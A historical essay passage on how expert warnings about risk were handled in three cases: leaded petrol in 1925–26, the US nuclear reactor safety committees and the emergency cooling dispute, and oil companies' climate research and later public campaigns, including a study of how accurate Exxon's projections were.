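The two sides differed most over the burden of proof. David Edsall, a Harvard dean with long experience of lead poisoning, said that the evidence already showed a hazard but that only a large, long study could show how serious it was. Aub and several others wanted the fuel kept off the market until someone had shown it was harmless. Most of the health officials were unwilling to ban it without evidence that it had hurt the public.

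Kehoe found about as much lead in the urine and faeces of ten unexposed men as in those of exposed men, which puzzled everyone. The unexposed men came from Columbus, where nobody sold leaded petrol. Kehoe's untreated guinea pigs contained lead as well, because he had kept them in a room where the company stored returned cans of the additive. Aub and Edsall said that healthy people did not normally excrete lead, so something must have gone wrong with the tests on the men.

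The original resolution called for an expert committee and a halt to sales until the committee reported. Howard objected "most strenuously" to the conference taking such a step. The delegates settled for praising Ethyl's own decision to suspend sales. Cumming had no legal power to order a halt, as he had told the delegates that morning.

### Was there an alternative?

In April 1925 Midgley told a meeting of the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only material available to stop knock. Kettering was more careful at the conference. He said that alcohols and benzol (crude benzene) allowed high compression without knock, but that this was not possible with the great volume of ordinary petrol, and nobody asked him why.

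Howard then said that benzol blends had supplied 70 per cent of Baltimore's motor fuel in 1923. He was making a point about safety, since benzol was poisonous too and he had heard of no harm in Baltimore, but his example also showed that an alternative to lead was already on sale.

The evidence on alcohol is even more awkward for GM. Kovarik reports that a blend with 10 to 20 per cent alcohol stopped knock as well as lead did, and that a Commerce Department study printed the week before the conference described the routine use of such blends in about two dozen countries. Midgley had called alcohol "the fuel of the future" in a 1922 memo to Kettering. According to an internal DuPont history, one motive for developing leaded petrol was to get high-compression engines on the road before oil ran short, because those engines could easily switch to alcohol when it did.

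The claim that no alternative existed was therefore false, and the men who made it knew that. They could have argued honestly that the alternatives were harder to supply. Americans were burning 12 billion gallons of petrol a year, so blending 10 per cent alcohol into all of it would have taken 1.2 billion gallons of alcohol. Alcohol also holds less energy than petrol. Benzol had killed many of the guinea pigs that breathed high concentrations of it in the Bureau's tests. Kovarik proves that GM knew of substitutes, but it is less clear that any of them could have replaced lead everywhere at a similar price.

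The critics lacked the information to argue for alternatives to lead. T. A. Boyd, a GM chemist, recalled that Hamilton confronted Kettering in a hallway, called him a murderer and told him there were thousands of better things to put in petrol. Kettering offered her twice her salary if she could name one, and she said she wouldn't work for him. Researchers in Kettering's laboratory could have named several, but the public could not read the laboratory's files on the subject until 1991.

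### The 1926 report and Kehoe's standard of proof

Cumming's committee consisted of university scientists, including Edsall, and took about seven months. It relied on a study of 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati. Of these, 134 drove cars that ran on leaded petrol or worked in garages and filling stations that handled it, 57 did similar jobs with unleaded petrol, and 61 worked in factories with heavy lead dust. The study found some damaged red blood cells and slight storage of lead, but no obvious lead poisoning. In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the fuel's sale and use.

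To judge the risk to the wider public, the committee relied on a test by Ethyl's laboratory, which found only 30 per cent of the lead in the exhaust and assumed that the rest had stayed in the engine. Kovarik objects that an engine can't store lead indefinitely. Kettering had told the conference that the bromine was there to carry the lead out of the engine. In the 1960s, independent scientists measured the air of American cities and found far more lead than the committee had expected.

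The committee acknowledged that it had studied few people for a short time. It warned that wider use might make the fuel more dangerous and that longer exposure might cause chronic disease. It urged Congress to pay for further research under the Surgeon General, and one member, C.-E. A. Winslow of Yale, wanted an intensive search for less poisonous additives. Neither the research nor the search took place. Ethyl went back to selling the fuel, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead.

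Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, took over the research. He was also a professor at the University of Cincinnati and headed a laboratory there named after Kettering. In 1928 he wrote that the industry should pay for further studies, since the committee had found no immediate danger. His group did most of the research on the subject for the next four decades, hence the "Kehoe problem" that Genus and Stirling describe.

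Kehoe built a theory on the puzzling 1925 finding that men who had never handled leaded petrol excreted lead. He reasoned that lead in the body was natural and that the body could cope with it up to a threshold. He set the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood, the level at which a doctor would notice symptoms. By that standard, anyone who was not visibly ill was safe. Critics had to prove otherwise, but Kehoe's employers funded most of the research in the field.

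The geochemist Clair Patterson provided the refutation. He was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, and found that lead from everyday surroundings kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Earlier researchers had mistaken the polluted levels of their own time for natural ones. The men Kehoe had considered unexposed, much like his guinea pigs, had probably taken in lead from a source he had overlooked. Patterson lost research funding after he went public. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman examined the teeth of 2,500 schoolchildren and found that those with more lead did worse at school.

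### The phase-out, and what had gone wrong

In 1973 American regulators ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol. From 1975 new cars had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust. Lead ruins these converters, so drivers needed unleaded petrol regardless of their views on health. Ethyl sued to keep lead in petrol and won at first, but in 1976 the full appeals court ruled that the government did not have to prove actual harm before regulating, which is close to what Aub had wanted in 1925. The United States banned the last leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Some small aircraft still use it.

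In the mid-1970s American children under six had an average of 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, above the threshold of 10 that American health authorities later set for lead poisoning in children. By 1996 the average was 3.6. Other sources of lead also declined in those years, but other countries saw similar falls when they removed lead from petrol. The World Bank estimated in 1996 that a global phase-out of leaded petrol would save more than ten times its cost in health care alone.

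Experts warned the decision-makers in time, so a lack of contact was not the problem. Nobody in 1925 could have measured how small amounts of lead affect a child's schoolwork, but the experts knew enough to justify testing the fuel before it was sold. Research on the fuel was not independent, first at the Bureau of Mines and then for decades under Kehoe. That cannot fully explain what happened, though, because the 1926 committee included one of the fuel's leading critics and still let it back on the market.

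The more basic failure was that no federal official had the power to make GM wait. Henderson pointed out that the government would have had that power if petrol were a food. GM would then have needed a study that satisfied the authorities, and would have had a reason to accept his terms in 1922. Because the government lacked that power, GM could refuse an independent study, start selling, and leave critics to prove harm afterwards.

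Hamilton told the conference about a similar case that had gone differently. During the First World War, British factories coated aeroplanes with a varnish containing a poisonous solvent, tetrachlorethane, which killed 12 workers. Members of Parliament questioned the Ministry of Munitions after every death, and the ministry had its chemists look for a replacement. In 1917, while Britain was desperate for fighter planes, the ministry announced that it had found a substitute and would stop using the solvent. It had an easier task than American regulators would have had, because it was dealing with one wartime industry rather than every motorist in the country.

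## Nuclear reactors and their safety committees, 1947 to 1973

Unlike General Motors, which could put lead in petrol without asking anyone's permission, the first builders of American nuclear reactors needed the government's approval, because it owned every reactor in the country. The government brought in safety experts almost from the start. In June 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the new federal agency in charge of nuclear weapons and nuclear power, set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller. The country's first full-scale nuclear power station opened ten years later.

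The committee reviewed each reactor's design and told the AEC whether the reactor would be safe enough. Teller thought engineers could not learn about reactors by trial and error, as they had with cars and aeroplanes. One error might endanger a whole city, so the trials had to take place on paper. As Mazuzan and Walker recount in *Controlling the Atom* (1984, reprinted 1997), an official history, the committee asked designers to imagine the worst possible accident and add equipment to prevent it. Members then tried to think of a worse accident, and if they could, the designer had to do more work.

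The first engineer on the committee objected that safeguards should be based on experience instead of theory, and resigned after one meeting. Teller's friends called the group the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". Teller was realistic about what it could achieve. In a paper in the files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC's regulatory successor, he and two colleagues warned that a big enough fool could defeat any safety system.

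### A rule for distance

By 1948 the committee had a rule of thumb for how far the public should live from a reactor:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

Power here means the heat a reactor produces, which is about three times the electricity it generates. A small reactor might produce 10 megawatts, or 10,000 kilowatts. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so the reactor needs an exclusion zone with a radius of one mile. A modern reactor of 3,000 megawatts, or 3 million kilowatts, needs a radius of about 17 miles. That zone would cover about 940 square miles, nearly the land area of Rhode Island.

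The committee assumed that nothing around the reactor would hold the radioactivity in, and that half of the fission products would drift away in a cloud. After allowing for the weather and for time to evacuate, it accepted that someone at the edge of the zone might receive 300 roentgens, a dose that can kill. It also wanted an area outside the zone without large towns or important industry. It set no formula for the size of this area because too much depended on local winds, water and geology.

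The rule suited the AEC's own reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, and at its testing station in Idaho, where land was plentiful. Electricity companies, however, wanted power stations close to their customers because transmission lines were expensive, and they could not realistically buy 940 square miles on the edge of a city.

### Containment and the move towards cities

General Electric designed a submarine reactor for West Milton, New York, 25 to 30 miles from Albany and two neighbouring cities. To protect these cities, its designers enclosed the reactor in a large steel shell that would hold in any radioactive material that escaped. The AEC's Argonne laboratory then put a research reactor near Chicago inside a gastight concrete building, and Westinghouse included containment in its design for Shippingport, Pennsylvania, the first full-scale power station. Nearly every American power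 reactor since then has had a containment building.

Engineers invented the shell, but the committee's rule gave them a strong reason to. The rule required so much land because it assumed that radioactivity would reach the open air, and a shell that prevented this removed that need. For the same reason, electricity companies later pressed manufacturers for more built-in safeguards, according to *The Commercial Demand is Born*, a history of the early market.

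Containment was partly a substitute for distance. In 1956 Senator Bourke Hickenlooper asked the committee, by then the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whether it would be wiser to keep reactors away from people. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, replied in the committee's place. He wrote that reactors, like chemical plants, were never absolutely safe, and that the AEC had to balance safety against the industry's need to grow. Within weeks the AEC approved Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City, with a double containment.

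The committee also made concessions. In 1958 it considered a small reactor at Elk River, Minnesota, close to a growing town. The applicant calculated that after a complete meltdown, a person standing in the path of the leaking gases at the boundary for eight hours would receive 4,800 rems to the thyroid. Clifford Beck, who ran the AEC's hazards evaluation branch, said later that year that anything over 200 rems would concern him. The committee approved the site on condition that the containment met its specified leak rate and the operator acquired more land. It admitted that it had relaxed its earlier practice.

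In 1962 the AEC replaced these case-by-case judgements with a regulation. It required an exclusion area around each reactor and a thinly populated zone beyond it. Industry leaders had opposed the exclusion area when the AEC proposed it in 1959, as the American Nuclear Society notes. The whole-body dose limit was 25 rems, about a twelfth of the dose in Teller's formula. But applicants could assume in their calculations that the containment would hold, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains. This assumption allowed much shorter distances despite the stricter dose limit.

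This supports the weak form of the claim for early contact. The committee's work led to a lasting safeguard, which also made it easier to build large reactors near cities.

### Why most reactors use ordinary water

The committee reviewed the designs that the AEC submitted to it. The commissioners would not consult it on how to weigh safety against the rest of the nuclear programme, which they decided themselves. They could also ignore its advice on individual reactors. In 1956 the committee said it had too little information to be sure that a reactor planned for Lagoona Beach, Michigan, could run there safely, but the AEC issued a construction permit anyway. The next year Congress required the committee to review every application, but the AEC still made the final decision.

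Meanwhile, other people had decided which kind of reactor the country would build. When a uranium atom splits, it releases fast neutrons. Most reactors slow these with a material called a moderator, because slow neutrons are more likely to split other uranium atoms. A coolant carries the heat away to make steam. The main designs differ in their choice of moderator and coolant.

| Design | Moderator | Coolant | Usual fuel |
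|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Enriched uranium |
| Heavy water | Water made with a heavier form of hydrogen | Heavy water | Natural uranium |
| Early gas-cooled | Graphite | Carbon dioxide | Natural uranium |
| Molten salt | Graphite | The liquid salt that contains the fuel | Uranium, which the reactor can make from thorium |
| Fast breeder | None | Liquid sodium | Plutonium and uranium |

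Light-water reactors are compact, so they suit submarines. Their weakness is the high pressure of their water. If a large pipe breaks, much of the water flashes into steam and escapes, and the core can overheat within a minute or so. In a gas-cooled graphite reactor, the coolant can't boil away, and the large block of graphite warms up slowly. A molten-salt reactor runs at low pressure, and its fuel is already liquid.

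Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, uses Arthur's theory of increasing returns to explain the success of light-water reactors. The US Navy adopted light water early for its submarines and spent heavily on developing it. When a civilian market appeared, light water had a long lead in experience, which government money helped to extend. The AEC paid for much of Shippingport, which naval engineers supervised, and the United States offered enriched uranium to European buyers on favourable terms. General Electric and Westinghouse also subsidized light water in the 1960s by selling early plants at fixed prices and taking the losses. Light water was entrenched by the time the rival designs were ready.

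That outcome had not been obvious. Nuclear Engineering International notes that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. The case has since become a standard example of lock-in. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) cite it in *A narrowing of AI research?* when they ask whether AI researchers have settled on one approach too soon.

It is harder to say how much safety the world lost by choosing light water. Cowan reports that light water is considered inferior to other designs, and Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) says it blocked alternatives that were safer and cheaper. But light water's faults are known from decades of use, while nobody has run a large fleet of molten-salt reactors, so their faults have had little chance to appear. Avoiding light water did not guarantee safety either, since the reactor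 that exploded at Chernobyl had a graphite moderator.

Nobody asked the people who studied reactor accidents to compare the designs before the country adopted the Navy's choice for civilian power. If they had been asked, they would have been arguing about civilian safety with an admiral who needed a submarine engine.

### The emergency cooling dispute

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the fission products are radioactive. In a large reactor, this heat alone can melt the core, so light-water reactors have an emergency system to flood the core if the normal cooling water escapes.

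Until the mid-1960s the AEC treated the containment building as the last defence in a reactor accident, but it became less reliable as reactors grew larger. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how reviewers of two large plants realised in 1966 that a molten core might burn through the reactor vessel and then breach the containment. They joked that the core would melt all the way to China, and the problem became known as the China syndrome.

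Some members of the safety committee wanted even stronger containments and several independent kinds of safety system. General Electric wanted to make emergency cooling so reliable that no core would ever melt. The AEC still required containment, but a task force it had appointed endorsed the industry's emphasis on cooling. The AEC then moved its research money from studying how molten cores behave to testing the cooling systems.

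Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed the AEC's Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, saw how much this changed. The AEC had been able to say that even the worst accident would harm no one outside the plant. Now it could say only that an accident that harmed the public was very unlikely, and nobody knew how unlikely. A 1957 study had estimated that a severe accident could kill up to 3,400 people. When the AEC updated that study in the mid-1960s, it obtained two estimates of the odds of a major accident but published neither. One contractor estimated one major accident for every 500 years of reactor operation, which would mean two a year with 1,000 reactors. Another method gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion for each year of operation.

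In November and December 1970, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model. The escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe before it could cool the core. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter written in the early 1970s, acknowledges that the model was too unrealistic to prove that real systems would fail. But the tests did prove that the AEC's computer programs had predicted the wrong result, and the AEC relied on such programs to judge real reactors. The safety committee had been asking for realistic tests for years, while electricity companies committed tens of billions of dollars to new plants.

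The AEC appointed a task force and, in June 1971, adopted interim standards that every reactor in operation or awaiting a licence could meet. The standards assumed that the core would keep its shape in an accident. In experiments at Oak Ridge, however, fuel rods had swollen, buckled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the permitted maximum. The AEC cancelled those experiments, also in June 1971. William Cottrell, Oak Ridge's director of nuclear safety research, protested that "no one really knows what will happen in a reactor core" that loses its coolant.

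Outsiders made this disagreement public. Daniel Ford, an economist in his twenties, and two physicists, Henry Kendall and James MacKenzie, belonged to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kendall later admitted that when they published their first report on emergency cooling, he had been unsure of the basic differences between the two main types of light-water reactor. In November 1971 they visited Oak Ridge and were surprised to find that the AEC's own experts mostly shared their doubts. They took home many AEC documents.

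A public hearing opened in January 1972. Ford and Kendall (1974) list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a consortium of 18 electricity companies, and an alliance of 60 citizens' groups advised by the Union of Concerned Scientists. The hearing board's members were AEC employees. Opponents accused the AEC of stifling a dissenting member of its staff.

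The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards chose to stay out of the argument. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), a letter to the AEC's chairman, it wrote that the public should receive its advice only in written consensus reports. This protected the committee's authority but kept the public from hearing any member who agreed with the critics.

The hearing lasted until July 1973, and in December the AEC announced new requirements for emergency cooling. A year later Congress abolished the agency and gave regulation to the separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For some time, insiders had held the knowledge that made these changes possible, but the decision did not change until outsiders with no stake in the programme took that knowledge to the press and a public hearing.

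### Weinberg leaves Oak Ridge

Weinberg was both a developer and a risk researcher. He had helped design the first large reactors during the war (National Academy of Sciences, *Alvin Weinberg*, 2024) and had run Oak Ridge for much of the time since. His laboratory was developing the molten-salt reactor, which he preferred for its safety, but the AEC was more interested in the fast breeder. He recalled in his 1994 autobiography that the agency had an office for fast breeders but none for thermal breeders, which included his reactor (excerpted in Energy from Thorium, *Quotes from Alvin Weinberg's autobiography*, 2022).

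Weinberg lost his post in 1973. Nuclear Green (2010), a blog sympathetic to his reactor, blames Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development at the AEC, and Chet Holifield, the congressman who had long overseen the nuclear laboratories. It includes a version of a much-repeated remark, usually attributed to Holifield, that it was time for Weinberg to leave nuclear energy. In a 2011 post, Nuclear Green says Weinberg's concern about safety brought him into direct conflict with both men.

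Weinberg gave a milder and more complicated account in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *A visit with Alvin Weinberg* (1995). He said Shaw had a "single-minded commitment" to building a fast breeder, which Weinberg didn't believe in. Holifield was furious because Weinberg had been working with two senators to turn Oak Ridge into a national environmental laboratory, a plan Holifield stopped when he heard of it. Weinberg agreed that the two men had wanted him out, but added that after 26 years as a director he had "left at an appropriate time".

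Safety was thus one cause among several, and it is hard to separate from the others because it was also Weinberg's reason for preferring molten salt. If he was punished for warning about reactors, he was also promoting his own laboratory's design when he gave the warning. He was about as close to the developers as a risk researcher could be, yet he failed to change their choice of reactor. He blamed himself for a different failure, saying he should have been "pounding on the table" about nuclear waste.

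### Deaths, costs and coal

The safety record of the reactors that followed is very good. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives these figures:

| Source of harm | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None |
| Fukushima, 2011 | About none from radiation, roughly 50 from the evacuation |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 35 soon afterwards, 4,000 projected from cancer |
| American coal power, 2004 | 23,600 in the year |
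| American coal power, 2010 | 13,200 in the year |

Parson asks what would happen if the United States replaced all its coal plants with Chernobyl-style reactors run by Soviet operators. He reckons the country could have up to three Chernobyl-scale accidents a year and still save thousands of lives. Three would kill about 12,100 people, 11,500 fewer than coal killed in 2004 but only 1,100 fewer than in 2010.

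The comparison depends on which deaths are counted. The estimate of 4,000 deaths covers about five million people, and estimates that include the rest of Europe are several times higher. The authorities in Fukushima have attributed more than 2,000 deaths to the hardships that followed the disaster there. Death counts also leave out the towns that people had to abandon. But even if the accidents' death tolls were much higher, coal, which kills people every year in normal operation, would still be the more dangerous way to make electricity.

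Part of the core melted at Three Mile Island, but very little radiation reached the public, probably in part because the reactor was inside a containment building. The Chernobyl reactor had no such building. The two accidents differed in too many other ways to show how many lives containment saved, but the Soviet Union offers a rough idea of what a country might have built without Teller's rule.

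Critics of the safety committees can argue that if safety demands made reactors too expensive, electricity companies burned coal instead and people died from the smoke. Libby had feared something like this in 1955, when he said that "unnecessary regulation" might end nuclear power before it got started. American coal plants generated about 2 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2004 and caused about 12 deaths for every billion. A large reactor generates about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so each one that replaced average coal plants would have saved over 90 lives in 2004. Burning coal also warms the climate, a danger that Weinberg discussed in the journal *Science* in 1974, the year after he left Oak Ridge.

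It is much less clear how many reactors the safety rules prevented. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* points out that American orders dried up five years before Three Mile Island, so fear after the accident can't have caused the decline. The date fits the cooling dispute, but also the 1973 oil crisis, after which electricity demand grew more slowly and borrowing became expensive. Cheap coal was a cause as well as a consequence. Weinberg thought Europe had gone further with nuclear power mainly because the United States had more coal.

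Some of the cost came from learning about problems late. The AEC began testing emergency cooling when dozens of plants were already under construction, and by then any serious change meant running the plants at lower power or rebuilding parts of them. If the same tests had been done ten years earlier, designers could have made changes on paper, as Teller had intended.

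## Oil companies and climate scientists, 1954 to 2003

Scientists had been mentioning global warming to the oil industry for twenty years when Weinberg wrote about it in 1974. The earliest known warning arose from an argument about smog in Los Angeles.

In 1950 Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), traced Los Angeles smog to hydrocarbons from cars, refineries and oil fields. Oil companies disputed his findings, and in 1953 they helped set up the Southern California Air Pollution Foundation to study the problem. Its trustees included the presidents of Union Oil and the local gas company, as John (2024) recounts in *New Evidence Reveals Fossil Fuel Industry Sponsored Climate Science in 1954*. Another trustee was Charles Kettering, whose laboratory had developed leaded petrol.

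### A grant for Keeling, and a lunch with the funders

In September 1954 the foundation asked Caltech to find out whether the carbon in the city's air came from petrol or from people burning rubbish. Samuel Epstein, a geochemist there, proposed comparing two forms of carbon. Coal and oil contain slightly less of the heavier form, carbon-13, than living plants do, so the proportion in an air sample can help show what people have been burning.

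Epstein's proposal, which Climate Files' *DeSmog Investigation* quotes at length, covered more than smog. Tree rings showed the share of carbon-13 had been falling since 1840, and he thought burning coal and oil could explain the decline. He added that the effect of changing carbon dioxide levels on the climate "may ultimately prove of considerable significance to civilization".

The foundation's $13,814 grant helped pay for the first carbon dioxide measurements by Charles David Keeling, a young researcher at Caltech. Keeling camped in forests, deserts and mountains across the western United States, and found to his surprise that the afternoon air held about 310 parts per million of the gas almost everywhere. A few stations in clean places could therefore track the level for the whole world. With government money, he set up instruments in Antarctica and on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa,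 and in 1960 he reported that the level was rising.

The industry played a small part in this. Caltech had spent only $2,156 of the grant by November 1955. Almost a year later about $9,000 was left, which the foundation let Caltech use for work on hydrogen. Keeling also had support from an Atomic Energy Commission contract. The American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024) argues that Epstein's remark about climate probably did not affect the foundation's decision, because the greenhouse effect was then an obscure and speculative subject.

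The foundation passed the remark on in March 1955, when it printed the whole proposal in a progress report and sent copies to its trustees and contributors, including the oil companies. The same report gave higher figures for refinery pollution than the industry's own consultants had.

On 6 April, leaders of the Western Oil and Gas Association had lunch with Lauren Hitchcock, a chemical engineer and the foundation's president. Hitchcock described the conversation the next day in a confidential memo, which John quotes in *Revealed*. The oilmen objected to the attention he was drawing to refinery fumes and to his "too broad" research programme. William Stewart of Union Oil told him they had expected the foundation to be "protective" and to publish "findings which would be accepted as unbiased", since people distrusted the industry's own findings. They had expected Hitchcock to act as research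 director for the oil industry.

That summer the foundation appointed a technical advisory committee that included a scientist from an oil company and an official of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's national association. In November its second progress report described carbon dioxide as "innocuous". Its 1956 report stated that about two-thirds of the carbon dioxide from burning in Los Angeles came from petroleum products, but didn't mention the climate. Hitchcock resigned in September 1956.

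The evidence is thin for John's view that "innocuous" may be one of the first examples of climate denial. The complaints she quotes from the memo are about refineries and the breadth of the research, and none mentions carbon dioxide. The gas doesn't sting the eyes or form smog, so a smog researcher might well have called it innocuous without prompting. In December 1955, with the new committee in place, the foundation also extended its support for Keeling by a year.

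The memo is much better evidence of capture on smog, where the funders said plainly what they wanted. They probably paid little attention to what Epstein had written about climate. John herself points out that nobody knows how closely the trustees read the reports.

### Teller's speech and the 1968 report

On 4 November 1959, the American Petroleum Institute and Columbia University's business school celebrated the oil industry's hundredth birthday with a symposium in New York. Edward Teller, who had led the first reactor safety committee, told the audience of more than 300 that they would have to look beyond fossil fuels, partly because supplies would run short and partly because carbon dioxide traps heat. *On its hundredth birthday in 1959, Edward Teller warned the oil industry* (Franta, 2018) reprints long extracts from his speech.

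Teller expected carbon dioxide in the air to be 16 per cent above normal by 1990, or about 360 parts per million. The measured figure was 354. He also said that a 10 per cent increase would cause enough warming to melt the icecap and submerge New York. Carbon dioxide passed that level in the early 1980s, and New York has not been submerged. Teller hadn't said how long the ice would take to melt, but an executive who wanted to ignore his accurate carbon dioxide forecast could easily have pointed to the one about New York.

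Robert Dunlop, the president of Sun Oil, spoke at the same event. In 1967, as chairman of the API, he testified to the Senate on whether the car of the future should be electric. He argued that electric cars would not pollute the air meaningfully less, since petrol engines would soon be clean. He discussed carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons, but not carbon dioxide.

In 1965 a White House science panel warned that carbon dioxide might cause marked changes in climate by 2000. DeSmog's *'Time is Running Out,' American Petroleum Institute Chief Said in 1965 Speech* reports that Frank Ikard, the president of the American Petroleum Institute (API), repeated this warning at the API's annual meeting. The API had also heard about carbon dioxide from Edward Teller.

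The API then paid for a fuller account. In 1968 Elmer Robinson and R. C. Robbins of the Stanford Research Institute, the industry's main pollution consultant, wrote that carbon dioxide was the only air pollutant that scientists had proved to be of global importance. They expected 400 parts per million by 2000 (the true figure was about 370) and said the possible damage "could be severe". The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) quotes their advice to work towards systems to control emissions. Most of their material came from the 1965 White House report, so the industry learned little that the government didn't already know.

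In 1972 the National Petroleum Council, an advisory body that included top oil executives, cited Robinson and Robbins in a report to the government. The council's report was much more cautious than they had been, according to Inside Climate News' *CO2’s Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry’s Radar*. The council thought it would take until at least 2000 to tell whether temperatures were rising significantly, and trusted society to find alternatives if they were. This plan meant waiting for clear proof and assuming that change would still be easy by then, which Collingridge would have recognised as a problem.

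### Exxon's own research

In July 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, told the company's management committee that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way people were changing the climate. The next year he told a wider group of managers that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 2 to 3°C. He thought there might be five to ten years before hard decisions about energy became critical.

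Exxon responded with research, as Inside Climate News' *Exxon’s Own Research Confirmed Fossil Fuels’ Role in Global Warming Decades Ago* recounts. From 1979 to 1982 it measured carbon dioxide in the air and the sea from a supertanker to learn how quickly the oceans absorb the gas. The answer would help it judge how soon the world might need to give up fossil fuels. The company budgeted more than $1 million for this over three years, while its research division spent $300 million a year. It also hired climate modellers, who worked with university scientists.

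In 1982 Roger Cohen, who ran a group of theoretical scientists at Exxon, reported a clear consensus that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C. He urged the company to publish its results despite the risk of awkward publicity, and it did. An internal briefing that year acknowledged that preventing the warming "would require major reductions in fossil fuel combustion".

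The contact was close, since the risk researchers worked for Exxon, used its money and equipment, and briefed its top managers. Some of the researchers hoped that good science would give the company a say in future climate laws. The head of the federal government's carbon dioxide research called the programme a model for other companies.

The research shrank in the mid-1980s, when the price of oil collapsed and Exxon cut its staff.

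### How accurate the forecasts were

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared Exxon's forecasts with the warming that followed. A search of 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers found 16 temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists produced 12 of these with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic colleagues. The other four came from outside research that the scientists reported to the company.

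The study compared each projection with observations on two measures, the speed of warming and the amount of warming for a given increase in the heat trapped by greenhouse gases. The second measure is fairer to a modeller who understood the climate but guessed wrong about how much fuel people would burn.

A projection counted as accurate if it differed from the observations by no more than the margin of error. Ten of the 16 projections passed the first comparison and 12 passed the second. Some graphs contained several projections for different levels of emissions. If each graph or table is counted once, 10 of 12 passed the first comparison and nine passed the second. The pass rate therefore ranges from 63 to 83 per cent, depending on the method.

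A vague forecast passes this test more easily, so Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's errors with those of a forecast of no change. A perfect projection scores 100 per cent, one with errors a third as large as the no-change forecast's scores 67 per cent, and one with larger errors than that forecast scores below zero.

| Projections | Average skill, warming over time | Average skill, warming for a given amount of trapped heat |
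|---|---|---|
| All 16 that Exxon's scientists reported | 67% | 67% |
| The 12 from Exxon's own models | 72% | 75% |
| 18 from universities and governments, 1970 to 2007 | 69% | 69% |
| Three that James Hansen of NASA gave Congress in 1988 | 38 to 66% | 28 to 81% |

The projections reported by Exxon's scientists averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, with an uncertainty of 0.04°C. University and government projections averaged 0.19°C. Exxon's scientists also expected human-caused warming to be detectable by 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, announced in 1995 that it had detected such warming.

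These averages include one weak result, the projection that Black showed to management in 1977, which overestimated warming and did worse than a forecast of no change. The first Exxon executives to hear about the danger therefore saw the least accurate projection, although Black was right about the cause and direction of the warming.

Seven of the sixteen projections came from a single model in 1985, so they count as fewer than sixteen independent successes. Two of the study's three authors disclose that they have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies. Even so, other researchers had already used the same method to judge academic models, and the company's documents are available to anyone who wants to repeat the work. The study is good evidence that Exxon knew about as much as climate scientists elsewhere did.

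### The public campaign, from 1989

In June 1988 Hansen told the Senate that global warming had begun, and politicians started discussing limits on emissions. An Exxon memo from that year proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1989 Exxon helped found the Global Climate Coalition, an alliance of large companies opposed to mandatory cuts.

The Global Climate Coalition contested climate science, paid for studies of what emissions cuts would cost, ran publicity campaigns and lobbied politicians (Brulle 2022, *Advocating inaction*). Its budget was $500,000 to $2 million a year, according to Grist, and it closed in 2002. Meanwhile Mobil, which merged with Exxon in 1999, paid to publish its opinions in the *New York Times*. Supran (2017) found that between 1989 and 2004 the advertisements by Mobil and then ExxonMobil overwhelmingly expressed doubt that warming was real, serious,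 human-caused or solvable.

Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, took the same position. In October 1997, shortly before governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol on cutting emissions, he told an oil congress in Beijing that there was time to understand the problem better. In 1999 he said that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or more often, sheer speculation". In 1994, one of Exxon's scientists had co-written a paper with a projection that later scored 97 per cent for skill. Raymond couldn't have known in 1999 how accurate the projection would prove, but his company's researchers had given him no reason to call such work speculation.

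Some of those researchers joined in. Cohen, who had reported the consensus in 1982, later published views against it, as did Edward David, the former head of Exxon's research division. An outsider can't tell whether they were protecting the company or had changed their minds. Close contact had not made them lasting advocates for the science.

ExxonMobil rejects the accusation that it misled people. In its 2015 statement, it said it had identified the potential risks, taken them seriously and researched them openly for decades. Its scientists have published more than 50 peer-reviewed papers and helped write four IPCC reports. The company acknowledged that its past membership of coalitions against "ineffective climate policies" exposed it to criticism. When the 2023 study appeared, a spokesman said that Exxon's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that critics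 had recast internal policy debates as disinformation. Michigan Public (2023) noted that the company had not addressed the study's specific findings.

The reply is fair about the research. Exxon did publish its results, and Supran and colleagues agree that it knew what other scientists knew and no more. But this doesn't explain why its executives kept telling the public that the science was too uncertain to act on.

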